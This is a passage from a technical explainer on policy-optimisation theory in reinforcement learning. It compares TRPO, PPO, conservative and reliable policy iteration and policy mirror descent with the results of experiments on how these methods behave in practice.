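1. **Penalty to constraint.** Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a smaller penalty that worked reliably. TRPO instead maximises the surrogate subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence.
2. **Maximum to average.** A limit in every state would mean one constraint per state, which is impractical. TRPO limits the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visited.
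3. **Exact to sampled advantages.** The program estimates values by adding up the rewards that follow each action. It weights each sample by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's, so that old data can serve to evaluate a new policy. The proof leaves out estimation error, though Schulman and colleagues say that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would carry over.
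4. **Quadratic approximation.** To find a direction for the update, TRPO treats the surrogate as linear in the network's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic. It then solves the resulting equations approximately, with about ten rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which never needs to store the full matrix.
5. **Line search.** Since these approximations can fail, TRPO starts with the longest step that they allow and shortens it until the surrogate has really improved and the KL divergence is really within the limit. Without this check, it occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

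The first change alone removes the guarantee. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a KL divergence of 0.01 in the worst state carries a penalty of 396, while the surrogate gain is at most about 14. If rewards are between 0 and 1, this makes the bound vacuous. From the theory, TRPO keeps the surrogate, which gives the right direction for improvement near the old policy, and the use of KL divergence to measure how far from that policy the surrogate can be trusted.

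### What TRPO's first experiments showed

Schulman and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01, as in the calculation above, in all their 2015 experiments with a simulated swimmer, hopper and walker. Their networks had between 364 and 8,206 parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

The most informative comparison was with the natural policy gradient, which moves in the same direction but uses a fixed penalty instead of a fixed KL limit. Even with the best step size from a range of those tried, the natural policy gradient never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. TRPO solved both tasks, on average over five runs. This supports controlling the KL divergence of each update, but not using the step size the theorem prescribes.

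On a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, they were also able to limit the maximum KL divergence instead of the average. Learning was somewhat slower with the maximum but otherwise similar, so using the average, the second departure from the theorem, did not visibly hurt learning there.

The results on seven Atari games were mixed. One version of TRPO scored 20.9 in Pong, where an earlier deep Q-learning program scored 20.0, but only 10.8 in Breakout, where the earlier program scored 168. The experimenters ran each game only once and warned that scores varied substantially between runs.

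Following the theorem exactly would have been slow. The step with the largest guaranteed gain changes the action probabilities about 1/56 as much as a typical TRPO step. If progress is roughly proportional to the size of the change, training the hopper would have taken more than 11,000 updates instead of 200, with a million simulated time steps per update.

### PPO's clip

PPO, which Schulman and four co-authors introduced in 2017, replaces TRPO's constraint with a change to the surrogate itself. Let ρ be the new policy's probability of a sampled action divided by the old policy's. TRPO's surrogate is an average of ρA over the samples. PPO maximises the average of

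min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A ),

where clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) is ρ itself inside that range and the nearer end of the range outside it. The width of 0.2 on either side is a common setting.

Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5. The table shows what happens at different new probabilities.

| Advantage | New probability | ρ | Without the clip | With the clip | Effect on the next update |
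|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the probability |
| +1 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 0.70 | 1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | Lowers the probability |

Once the probability of a good action passes 0.6, the clip stops the objective from increasing further, so the sample no longer contributes to the update. The same happens for a bad action once its probability falls below 0.4. In the last row, the probability of a bad action has mistakenly gone up. The minimum is then the unclipped term, so the next update can bring the probability back down.

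At the start of each round, the new policy equals the old one, so every ρ is 1 and the clip does nothing. The clip matters later because PPO makes several passes over the same data, and each pass moves the policy a little further from the old one.

However, the clip only removes the incentive to move ρ further on a given sample. Because all states share the network's parameters, updates for other samples can still push ρ out of the range, and how often this happens has to be measured. Even if every ρ stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the theorem would not guarantee improvement. The total variation distance could still reach 0.1, where the penalty is 396 and the surrogate gain is at most 20.

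### Safe policy iteration

Some researchers have tried to keep the guarantee and make the steps longer. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, return to mixtures but replace some of the worst-case quantities with ones that describe the actual policies. Let D be the average distance between the current policy and the target policy over visited states, on a scale from 0 to 2. Let S be the difference between the target policy's highest and lowest expected advantage in any state. Then the best mixing weight and its guaranteed gain are

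α = (1−γ)Ā / (γDS) and gain ≥ Ā² / (2γDS),

as long as α comes out no larger than 1. With γ = 0.99, Ā = 1, D = 1 and S = 2, the weight is about 0.005 and the guaranteed gain about 0.25. Both are 200 times the corresponding figures for conservative policy iteration. If D and S take their largest possible values, the two methods give the same guarantee.

The result also partly justifies TRPO's use of an average. The penalty in the underlying bound is the product of S and the average distance between the policies over visited states. But S depends on the extremes over all states, so a large change in a rarely visited state can still spoil the guarantee.

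Much of the gain disappears when the program must learn from samples. Estimating extremes over all states takes too much data, so the sampled version falls back on the theoretical maximum of the values and the largest policy change in any state. If the target policy differs completely from the current one in even one state, the mixing weight is no larger than in conservative policy iteration.

Checking one proposed update by sampling also takes many steps. With γ = 0.99, Metelli and colleagues' formula gives about 66,000 simulations of 706 steps each, or about 46 million steps in total, to estimate Ā to within 1 unit with 95% confidence.

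They also prove that the exact version of the algorithm approaches the optimal policy, assuming that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency Δ. After N updates, the shortfall is at most 8γ/(NΔ²(1−γ)³). If every state accounts for at least 0.1% of visits and γ = 0.99, this bound guarantees a shortfall below 1 only after about eight trillion updates. Metelli and colleagues acknowledge that exact policy iteration has a far better guarantee, and they intend the cautious methods for cases in which the greedy policy is unreliable.

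Metelli and colleagues tested their algorithms on chains of states, a prison problem and a simplified form of blackjack. Summarising these results, Eshwar and colleagues write that ordinary policy iteration often learns quickly but may stall or oscillate, while the cautious methods learn more slowly and sometimes end up with better policies.

Nino Vieillard and colleagues adapted conservative policy iteration for neural networks in 2020. An exact mixture would require the program to store every earlier greedy policy, so they trained a network to imitate the mixture instead. They tested the method on the pole-balancing task and some Atari games. The imitation introduces an error that Kakade and Langford's theorem does not cover.

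### Reliable policy iteration

The methods above make the improvement step more cautious. Reliable Policy Iteration (RPI), by Eshwar and colleagues, keeps the greedy step and makes the evaluation more cautious. Write f for an estimated value function and Tf for the result of putting f into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for the current policy. From the functions that the approximator can represent, RPI chooses a new estimate that satisfies

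Tf ≥ f ≥ previous estimate

for every state and action, and among those it takes the one farthest from the previous estimate.

If Tf ≥ f, then f is nowhere above the true values, because applying T repeatedly never lowers the estimate and converges to the true values. For the toymaker who never spends, estimates of 15 and 5 for the two states satisfy this condition, since the right-hand sides of the Bellman equations come to 15 and 5.1. The true values are higher, at 15.5 and 5.6.

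The estimates that misled the toymaker fail this test. The estimated value of the unsuccessful state under the policy of always spending is about 13.6, but the Bellman equation gives only 11.9.

Conservative Reliable Policy Iteration (CRPI) combines this evaluation with a mixture of the old and the greedy policy. It chooses the mixing weight with a version of the performance difference lemma that uses estimated values instead of true ones. The guarantee is weaker because it only ensures improvement over the estimate. If a policy is worth 10 and its estimate is 6, a guaranteed improvement of 0.5 means only that the next policy is worth at least 6.5.

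These guarantees hold for any approximator, including a neural network, but they have drawbacks. The inequalities must hold for every state and action, and a program can check this only if the MDP is known and small. The first estimate must satisfy Tf ≥ f, which lowering all estimates by a constant can achieve if the approximator allows it. The algorithm may also get stuck because no better function satisfies the constraints. Eshwar and colleagues regard this as the tradeoff for avoiding harmful updates. Their proof that CRPI comes close to the optimum also assumes that every policy along the way visits the states and actions an optimal policy uses sufficiently often, and that the approximator always contains a suitable estimate close to the true values.

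They tested both methods on a stock-keeping problem with 50 stock levels and on a chain of 50 states. In the stock-keeping problem, conservative and safe policy iteration estimated values very accurately, but RPI had lower estimates and found better policies on average. RPI also had the best average results on the chain, although they say in their introduction that CRPI often finds better final policies there. Conservative policy iteration learned very slowly on the chain. The chain results use the best of ten random sets of features for each algorithm, so all the algorithms look better than they would in ordinary use.

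For larger problems, Eshwar and colleagues modified DDPG, a deep reinforcement-learning method for continuous actions, by adding a penalty for value estimates that break the inequality Tf ≥ f. They dropped the requirement that estimates never fall and aimed to satisfy the inequality in only 75% of cases, so the theorem no longer applies. Over five runs per task, the modified method had an average score of 320 on a simulated walker, compared with 200 for ordinary DDPG, and 208 on a four-legged robot, compared with 183, though with much more variation between runs. They did not compare it with TRPO or PPO.

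In both small problems, RPI's full greedy steps did better on average than CRPI's cautious ones. So good results did not require small steps when the values were reliably not too high.

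## Do small steps also cancel errors and reach the best policy?

The guarantees of Kakade and Langford and of TRPO cover one update at a time. A small enough step will not make the policy worse, but the guarantees don't establish where a long series of steps leads. For steps with a KL penalty, later theory uses a simple formula to support two stronger claims: errors from different rounds can cancel, and the policy eventually becomes optimal.

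### The penalised greedy step

In each state, the penalised greedy step chooses the action probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(a) q(a) − λ KL(p, π),

where q(a) is the estimated value of action a, π is the old policy and λ is the weight of the penalty. To solve this, let π_new(a) = π(a) exp(q(a)/λ) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing q in terms of π_new turns the expression into

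λ log Z − λ KL(p, π_new).

The first term does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best choice is therefore p = π_new. With η = 1/λ, the rule is

new policy ∝ old policy × exp(ηq).

If two actions are equally likely and the estimated value of one is higher by 1, a step with η = 0.1 raises that action's probability from 50% to 52.5%, while the greedy step raises it to 100%.

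Each round multiplies the policy by another factor of this kind. After k rounds from a uniform start,

π_k ∝ exp( η (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k) ).

This policy depends on the sum of all the estimates so far, and hence on their average, whereas the greedy policy depends only on the latest estimate.

Updates of this type are called policy mirror descent. *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (Chelu and Precup, 2024) explains that the family also allows other measures of distance and includes ordinary policy iteration as the case with no penalty. With the KL divergence, it gives the natural policy gradient. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that for a policy with a separate score for every state and action, the natural gradient update is exactly the rule above, with advantages in place of values. Using advantages doesn't change the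 update, because V(s) is the same for every action and cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. TRPO also follows the natural gradient, but its network can only approximate the rule.

### A toymaker with recurring errors

The toymaker example shows how errors can cancel in the sum. As long as the toymaker spends with the same probability in both states, the successful state is worth 9.9 more than the unsuccessful one, and spending is worth 0.67 more than not spending. Now suppose that in odd rounds, the estimate is 2.5 too low for the successful state and 2.5 too high for the unsuccessful one, so spending looks 0.68 worse than not spending. In even rounds, the errors are reversed, and spending looks 2.02 better.

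The table shows the probability of spending after each round, starting from 50% with η = 1. In the last column, the first round's error repeats in every round.

| Round | Greedy step, alternating errors | Penalised step, alternating errors | Penalised step, same error every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 100% | 79% | 20% |
| 3 | 0% | 66% | 12% |
| 4 | 100% | 94% | 6% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

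The greedy toymaker stops spending in every other round and loses 6.7 in each state each time. With the penalty, the alternating errors cancel when summed, and the toymaker settles on the right policy. But if the errors are biased in the same direction, averaging them makes the toymaker more certain of the wrong policy.

A shared bias is harmless only if it favours no action over another, as in the Tetris example. Random errors lie between the extremes in the table. If they are independent and have a mean of zero, their average shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it is a tenth of its original size.

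### One factor of the horizon instead of two

Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, turned this averaging into a bound. They analysed value iteration, which applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once per round instead of solving the equations. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the errors in successive rounds, each with an entry for every state and action, and let ‖ε‖ be the size of the largest entry. In the form given by Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, the bound is

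shortfall ≤ 2/(1−γ) × [ ‖(ε₁ + … + ε_k)/k‖ + (2q_max + λγ ln|A|)/k ],

where q_max is the largest estimated value and |A| is the number of actions.

The classical bound, which has the same form for value iteration and policy iteration, is 2γ/(1−γ)² times the largest ‖ε‖. It takes the size of each error separately, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel. The newer bound lets them cancel by averaging the errors before taking the size. It also has only one factor of 1/(1−γ), because an average does not accumulate from round to round.

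With γ = 0.99 and errors of at most 0.01, the classical bound is 198. The errors add at most 2 to the newer bound, even if they all have the same sign. In the chain example where the classical bound is tight, they add almost nothing to the newer bound, because each state's errors cancel from one round to the next.

Small steps have a slower guarantee. If values can reach 100, the last term of the bound is about 40,000/k, which falls below 1 only after 40,000 rounds. Exact policy iteration guarantees the same accuracy within 459 rounds.

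The theorem also assumes that the program carries out the penalised greedy step exactly, which would require keeping every value network it has trained. TRPO and PPO instead adjust a single policy network, and its imperfect fit adds further error. Vieillard and colleagues warn that some of their assumptions fail with neural networks.

### Do the errors of neural networks cancel?

Errors may not cancel, because each value network usually starts training from the previous one, on overlapping data, and so may repeat its mistakes. In *StaQ*, Davey, Shilova and colleagues (2025) measured how far this happens. They used two small control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, for which a software library can calculate every state's value exactly. Comparing the exact values with the network's estimates gives the true error in every state.

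Their method adds a small reward for randomness, so old estimates fade from the sum. At their settings, each estimate loses about 3% of its weight per round. If the errors were independent, averaging them with these weights would shrink their typical size to about an eighth. Over 50 runs, the largest entry of the averaged error fell below that of the latest error as training went on. So some cancellation occurs with neural networks, although these tasks are tiny and the experimenters updated the policy exactly.

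For larger tasks, Davey and colleagues built a program, StaQ, that keeps the last M value networks and adds up their outputs. It needs no policy network, so the update introduces no error of its own. They tested it on five simplified Atari games, with 20 runs per game. With M = 1, which removes the KL penalty, learning could be unstable and sometimes collapsed. Performance rose almost steadily as M increased. Keeping 100 networks was as good as keeping all of them in most games, and keeping 300 was practically as good in every game.

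The StaQ experiments also included a TRPO-style update with the same method of evaluation. StaQ with 300 networks scored 115 in Seaquest, against 3 for the TRPO-style update, and 44 against 11 in Breakout. The gap was small in Space Invaders (229 against 203) and Freeway (62 against 61). These results fit the averaging theory, but they do not isolate the effect of averaging, because a longer memory also makes the policy change more slowly, which gives the next value network a steadier target to learn.

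Davey and colleagues also extended the theory from value iteration to policy iteration. Their bounds still average the errors, but they lose the better dependence on the horizon and again contain at least two factors of 1/(1−γ). The averaged errors now include the damage done by bad improvement steps, which can be 2γ/(1−γ) times the evaluation error, the same worst case as for a single greedy step in the classical proof.

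Kitamura and colleagues constructed errors that do not cancel. In random 5-by-5 mazes, they added random errors between 0 and 100 to the estimates every hundredth round and kept the estimates exact in between. No negative errors offset the positive ones, so the average error tends towards 0.5 instead of zero. The policy kept oscillating with a weak penalty. It did become optimal with stronger penalties, presumably because the remaining bias was about the same for every action, but this took much longer. The example shows how slow averaging can be when errors are rare and large.

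### Why climbing uphill can reach the optimum

Cancelling errors would be of little use if the updates stopped at a mediocre policy. Gradient methods can reliably find the maximum of a concave function, because its slope is zero only at the maximum. The value of a policy is not concave. Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 for choosing the correct door in two rooms in a row, and chooses correctly with probability p in each. Ignoring discounting, its value is p². At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, whereas a concave function with the same values at p = 0 and p = 1 would be at least 0.5 there. The slope is also zero at p = 0, which is the worst possible policy.

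The performance difference lemma explains why such traps are limited. It implies that the current policy's shortfall from the optimal policy equals the discounted sum of the current policy's advantages along the optimal policy's path. If there is any shortfall, some state on that path must have an action with a positive advantage. In the example, that state is the second room, where the correct door has an advantage of 1. But the program never gets there because it never opens the first correct door, and the gradient includes only rooms the program reaches.

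If some episodes start in the second room, the trap disappears. Agarwal and colleagues prove the general result for policies with a separate probability for every state and action. A policy's shortfall is at most the slope in the best direction times a distribution mismatch factor, which compares the states the optimal policy visits with those where training starts. If that factor is finite, a policy with zero slope in every permitted direction must be optimal.

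Progress can still be very slow when the factor is finite. For an MDP as small as the toymaker's, with γ = 0.99 and perfect coverage of the states, Agarwal and colleagues' bound for plain gradient ascent guarantees a shortfall below 1 only after about 250 trillion rounds. They also analyse a chain in which only one of four actions leads towards the reward. With 602 states, a policy that chooses this action less than a quarter of the time has a gradient smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, yet falls at least 75 short of the optimum.

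The natural policy gradient avoids this problem if the advantages are exact, because it multiplies probabilities by exp(ηA) in every state, however rarely the policy visits it. Agarwal and colleagues show that its shortfall after k rounds is at most

2 / ((1−γ)² k),

for rewards between 0 and 1 and any number of states and actions. With γ = 0.99, it takes at most 20,000 rounds to bring the shortfall down to 1.

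The proof tracks the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the current one. If the initial policy is uniform, this divergence starts at no more than ln|A| in each state. Each round reduces it in proportion to the current shortfall, apart from a correction bounded by the total improvement in value. The shortfalls therefore sum to at most 2/(1−γ)² over all rounds if η is at least (1−γ) ln|A|. Since the policy never gets worse, its latest shortfall is no larger than the average.

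This argument requires only that, averaged over the states the optimal policy visits, the current values are at least as high for the optimal policy's actions as for the current policy's. The performance difference lemma guarantees this for every policy, so the argument doesn't need concavity.

### What the proofs assume about TRPO and PPO

Lior Shani, Yonathan Efroni and Shie Mannor proved convergence for an adaptive version of TRPO. According to Agarwal and colleagues, with exact updates its shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of rounds, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds. Convergence is faster with a regularisation term in the objective. But the result covers only policies stored in a table, with a finite number of states.

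When a program has to estimate values from a limited set of features, the guarantee for the natural policy gradient weakens. Leaving out constants and sampling error, Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the eventual loss for a simple class of policies is

√D / (1−γ)^1.5 × root-mean-square error,

where D is the mismatch with the states that the optimal policy visits. The power of 1.5 lies between the classical bound and that of Vieillard and colleagues. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 and perfect coverage, the loss is about 10.

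In *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove convergence for a variant of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of the clip, with neural networks for both the policy and the values. The best policy it finds in K rounds falls short of the optimal policy by at most a constant divided by √K.

This theorem comes closest to describing working programs, but its conditions are demanding. The value network must be able to represent the values of every possible policy, and the states visited in training must overlap sufficiently with those the optimal policy visits. The networks have a single hidden layer, and the required width of the policy network grows at least as fast as K⁶, where K is the number of updates. TRPO's hopper was trained with 200 updates, which makes K⁶ 64 trillion, while the networks in those experiments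 had only a few thousand parameters. A network as wide as the theorem requires behaves almost like a linear model, which makes the proof possible but limits its relevance to the small networks that Schulman and colleagues trained.

Coverage is also a problem in practice. StaQ failed to learn the task with the underpowered car, even though its policy update was exact. Davey and colleagues ran a uniformly random policy on this task for five million steps and never saw a reward. With no reward to learn from, StaQ stayed close to the random policy, which its bonus for randomness favoured. It learned the task once Davey and colleagues made it repeat each action for several steps while exploring.

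### Does noise call for a stronger penalty?

With exact values, the theory gives no reason to take small steps. A larger step size η never worsens the bound for the natural policy gradient. Chelu and Precup cite a 2023 result by Johnson and colleagues that policy mirror descent with suitable step sizes reduces the shortfall by a factor of γ per round, as policy iteration does. These step sizes grow so large that the penalty on the greedy policy becomes negligible. If a penalty helps in practice, it must be because the values contain errors.

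The averaging theory predicts that the best penalty is stronger when evaluation is noisier, as long as the errors change from round to round. It also predicts that a stronger penalty won't correct a persistent bias and will slow learning when the estimates are accurate.

By contrast, according to Davey and colleagues, a 2023 analysis by Zhan and colleagues gives the fastest convergence and the smallest final loss when there is no KL penalty. That analysis assumes only a limit on the size of each error, so it has to allow for errors that all point in the same direction, like those in the last column of the toymaker's table. Whether a penalty should help therefore depends on how errors in successive rounds are related, which policy iteration does not determine.

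In the maze experiment, stronger penalties stopped the oscillation and slowed learning, both consistent with the averaging theory. Kitamura and colleagues concluded that the penalty should rise only when the errors are large. They proved a version of the bound in which each round's error is weighted by that round's η. If one round in 100 has an error of 50 and the others have none, the plain average is 0.5. Giving the bad round a hundredth of the usual weight reduces the average to 0.005.

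Their program cannot measure its true errors, so it uses the largest temporal-difference error (the gap between an estimate and its training target) in each batch of data. With neural networks, it learned stably even without a target network, the slowly changing copy that normally steadies training. Under these conditions, methods with a constant penalty oscillated badly or failed to converge. However, temporal-difference errors also reflect chance in the task, so they are only a rough guide to how wrong the estimates are. A stricter test would set the noise to several known levels and check whether the best penalty rises with the noise.

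TRPO may adjust its penalty in a similar way without measuring errors. For a small step, the KL divergence is roughly η² times half the variance of the estimated advantages. Doubling all the advantage estimates therefore halves η under a fixed KL limit, so a round with very noisy estimates gets less weight in the sum. The natural policy gradient with a fixed penalty does not make this adjustment, which may be one reason it failed on the hopper and the walker. But a fixed limit also reduces η when the true advantages are large, so the comparison with TRPO cannot show that noise made the difference.

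## Do working TRPO and PPO programs behave as the theory says?

The case for small steps assumes that updates point roughly uphill, that value estimates are accurate, that a gain in the surrogate means a gain in reward, and that successive policies stay close together. A researcher can check all four in a running program. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, checked the first three in TRPO and PPO. They used three tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which a hopper, walker or humanoid learns to move. The networks had two layers of 64 units, and each update used 2,048 time steps of experience, a typical amount at the time.

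### Noisy gradients and inaccurate values

To see how noisy the updates were, the researchers froze a policy and estimated its gradient ten times from separate data. They compared the estimates with each other and with a nearly exact gradient computed from millions of time steps. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Estimates from about 2,000 time steps agreed poorly with each other and with the nearly exact gradient. Agreement got worse as training went on, and it was worst for the humanoid, the hardest task. The programs kept improving even though the similarity to the nearly exact gradient was sometimes zero or negative.

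Updates with poor gradient estimates can still make progress, because the errors can cancel over many updates, much as errors in the values can. Suppose each update has length 1 and a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to the true gradient. If the errors are independent and the true gradient stays the same, 100 updates add up to 10 units in the right direction and about 10 units of noise, so the total has a similarity of about 0.7. This works only if the steps are small enough that the true gradient hardly changes during those updates. That reason for taking small steps is not part of TRPO's theorem. Cancellation can't be the full explanation, though, because Ilyas and colleagues also found that better gradient estimates can require lower learning rates and can even lead to degenerate behaviour.

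The value networks matched their training targets well but differed from the true values by about 50% in states held out from training. The targets can differ from the true values because they are estimates made from the previous value network and the estimated advantages. Errors this large make the classical bound for approximate policy iteration vacuous, so it cannot explain why these programs learned.

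TRPO and PPO tolerate such errors better than a greedy step would because they use the value network mainly as a baseline. They subtract the estimated value of a state from the total reward that followed an action there. An error in that estimate affects all actions in the state equally, so it cancels on average. But a good baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Ilyas and colleagues found that a nearly exact value function, fitted to five million time steps, reduced the noise far more than the program's own value network did. When the gradient was estimated from 2,000 time steps, the network was only slightly better than no baseline. Yet programs trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward, and the theory doesn't explain why such a small improvement in the gradient matters so much.

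### When the surrogate rises and the reward falls

Ilyas and colleagues then moved the policy's parameters by different amounts along an update's direction and computed the surrogate and the true reward at each point. Early in training, the two rose and fell together. Later, with the usual amount of data, a step that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward.

With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much better, which suggests that most of the mismatch came from sampling error. PPO's steps still led to lower reward even with the extra data. Since the surrogate has the right slope at the old policy, a short enough step along an exact gradient must raise the true reward. PPO's steps may have been too long, or its repeated passes over the same data may have changed their direction. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, and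 Ilyas and colleagues don't explain why PPO succeeds anyway.

These results describe small programs from 2018, and batches have often been much larger since. A 2021 OpenAI study of PPO, described below, used 65,536 time steps per round, 32 times as many. The 2018 results suggest that TRPO's surrogate would be more reliable with that much data, but they don't suggest the same for PPO's.

### How much of PPO's success comes from its code?

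Researchers commonly credited the clip for PPO's lead over TRPO. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared the published description with the standard program and found nine further changes, which they call code-level optimisations. The program

- clips changes in the value estimates, much as PPO clips changes in the policy;
- divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, and clips extreme ones;
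- rescales observations to have mean 0 and variance 1, and clips extreme ones;
- starts from specially scaled random weights;
- uses the hyperbolic tangent between layers;
- lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks;
- limits the overall size of each gradient.

"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" tested PPO with all 16 on/off combinations of value clipping, reward scaling, special initial weights and a falling learning rate. For each combination, a range of learning rates was tried, and results were compared using five simulated humanoids and five walkers trained at the best one. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the falling learning rate each had a large effect on reward and were necessary for PPO's best results.

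The main experiment added the same kind of changes to TRPO and removed them from PPO. Each average below comes from at least 80 trained policies.

| Program | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with code-level changes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with them | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with them but without the clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

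In the comparison people usually made, standard PPO beats plain TRPO by 501 on the walker, 470 on the hopper and 220 on the humanoid. When neither method has the code-level changes, PPO trails by 56 on the walker and leads by only 99 on the hopper and 88 on the humanoid. Most of PPO's apparent advantage therefore came from the code-level changes.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the choice between TRPO and PPO matters less than these details, which is right on average. They also say that the choice had no significant effect once the code was the same, which overstates the result. On the humanoid with the changes, TRPO scored 224 higher than PPO, and the 95% confidence intervals (979 to 1,083 for TRPO and 785 to 827 for PPO) are far apart. Without the changes, PPO was clearly ahead.

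The effect of reward scaling is especially hard to explain with the theory. Dividing all rewards by the same positive number divides all values and advantages by it too, so the greedy policy stays the same. TRPO's exact step would also stay the same, because its length depends only on the KL limit. If scaling matters in practice, it probably does so by affecting how well the networks train.

### Does clipping keep the policy close?

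PPO with code-level changes but no clip scored lower than standard PPO on the walker and the hopper and slightly higher on the humanoid. On all three tasks, it scored higher than PPO with the clip but no code-level changes. The comparison with standard PPO is not quite fair, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best code-level changes for the version without the clip but kept the standard ones for standard PPO.

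However, the search gave the unclipped version policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than those for standard PPO. A lower learning rate also keeps the new policy close to the old one, so this experiment replaced one limit on the size of policy updates with another.

Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far successive policies moved apart on the humanoid task. The ratio ρ between the new and old probabilities of an action repeatedly went above 1.2, the upper end of PPO's clipping range, in PPO with and without the code-level changes and in TRPO, which has no limit on ρ. But the average KL divergence stayed small in all three. The rest of the code affected how the KL divergence changed under the same clip. It rose steadily in PPO without the changes, while in standard PPO it peaked halfway through training and then fell.

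Some ratios can be large even when the average KL divergence is small. For example, a policy might choose a continuous action from a normal distribution, and an update might shift the mean but not the spread. If the KL divergence is 0.01, about 15% of the samples have ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, and the largest ratio among 2,048 samples is typically around 1.6. The largest ratio can therefore be expected to exceed the limit, and it is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed overall.

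So the clip does not enforce its own limit, and a program can do well without it. But all the successful programs still limited how far the policy could move in some way, so these experiments do not show that trust regions are unnecessary. They do count against the theorem's step size, because the best KL limits that Engstrom and colleagues found for TRPO were between 0.04 and 0.13, roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times the largest step for which TRPO's bound can guarantee an improvement at γ = 0.99.

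### Large-scale tests of the design choices

In the largest study of these choices, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They built one program with over 50 settings and varied related settings together at random, because the best value of one may depend on another, as the best learning rate may depend on the batch size. They compared the values of each setting by the 95th percentile of their results, which is roughly the best result a practitioner could expect from trying 20 random combinations of the other settings.

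PPO's objective was the best on four of the five tasks and among the best on the fifth. The plain policy gradient and a related method called V-trace did worse on all five. Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that keeping the new policy close to the old one, which neither of these methods does, is crucial for learning quickly. They think the two methods did worse because neither handles data from an older policy well, and a batch becomes such data as the policy changes over several passes.

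This is consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' success without the clip. They tuned the learning rate carefully for that version, whereas the scoring in the Google study favors methods that work over many combinations of settings. The score also covers the whole learning curve, so slow learning lowers it even if the method ends well. The clip may help mainly by making PPO less sensitive to the learning rate.

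The Google team confirmed that details outside the theory can matter as much as the objective. Starting with smaller weights in the policy's last layer raised performance on the humanoid by 66%, because the first actions were then small and hardly depended on the state. Rescaling observations was crucial on four of the five tasks. Rescaling the values was crucial on two and harmful on one, and the team suspect it changes how fast the value network learns. Value clipping, which the standard PPO program included, made results worse at every setting they tried.

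### Close to which policy?

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, reject the usual argument for a trust region, although Schulman was the lead author of both TRPO and PPO. They argue that the speed at which the policy changes matters, not its closeness to the policy that collected the data.

PPO uses the old policy in two separate ways. It uses the old policy's probabilities to reweight old data, so for this purpose the old policy has to be the one that collected the data. It also uses the old policy as a reference point that the new policy should stay close to, and any recent policy could fill that role.

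In ordinary PPO the two are the same, so Hilton and colleagues separated them by delaying the data. Their program stored each batch and trained on it only several rounds later. They tested three versions on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark:

- With a recent policy for both purposes, the correction was wrong, and training became very unstable after even a short delay.
- With the policy that had collected the data for both purposes, short delays slowed learning, though the tighter hold on the policy helped when the data were very old.
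- With the policy that had collected the data for the correction and a recent one as the anchor, performance hardly suffered until the delay reached about eight rounds, or more than 500,000 time steps.

This result is hard to reconcile with TRPO's argument. The correction covers action probabilities but not the mismatch in states, which is the error that TRPO's theorem guards against. In these games, that mismatch seems to have done little harm over eight rounds. The result fits policy mirror descent better, because that method penalizes distance from the previous policy wherever the data come from. But staying close to the policy that produced the data did help when the data were very old, which suggests that the mismatch eventually matters.

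Hilton and colleagues also used their account to predict how a new variant of PPO would behave, and the prediction held, which is rare in this literature. In ordinary PPO, smaller batches make the anchor more recent, which changes how fast the policy can move. If that speed is what matters, a program should behave the same at any moderate batch size once its anchor has the right age and settings such as the learning rate are scaled to match. They tested this on a close relative of PPO that uses a moving average of past networks as its anchor. Cutting the number of games running in parallel from 256 to 1 changed the final normalised score by only 0.052 on average, and by 0.019 without one outlying game.

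### When the network stops telling states apart

A policy network turns each state into features and computes action probabilities from them. In *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), Skander Moalla and colleagues studied PPO runs in which these features became less and less varied until performance collapsed. The clip, which is meant to limit how much the policy changes in an update, did not prevent this sudden collapse.

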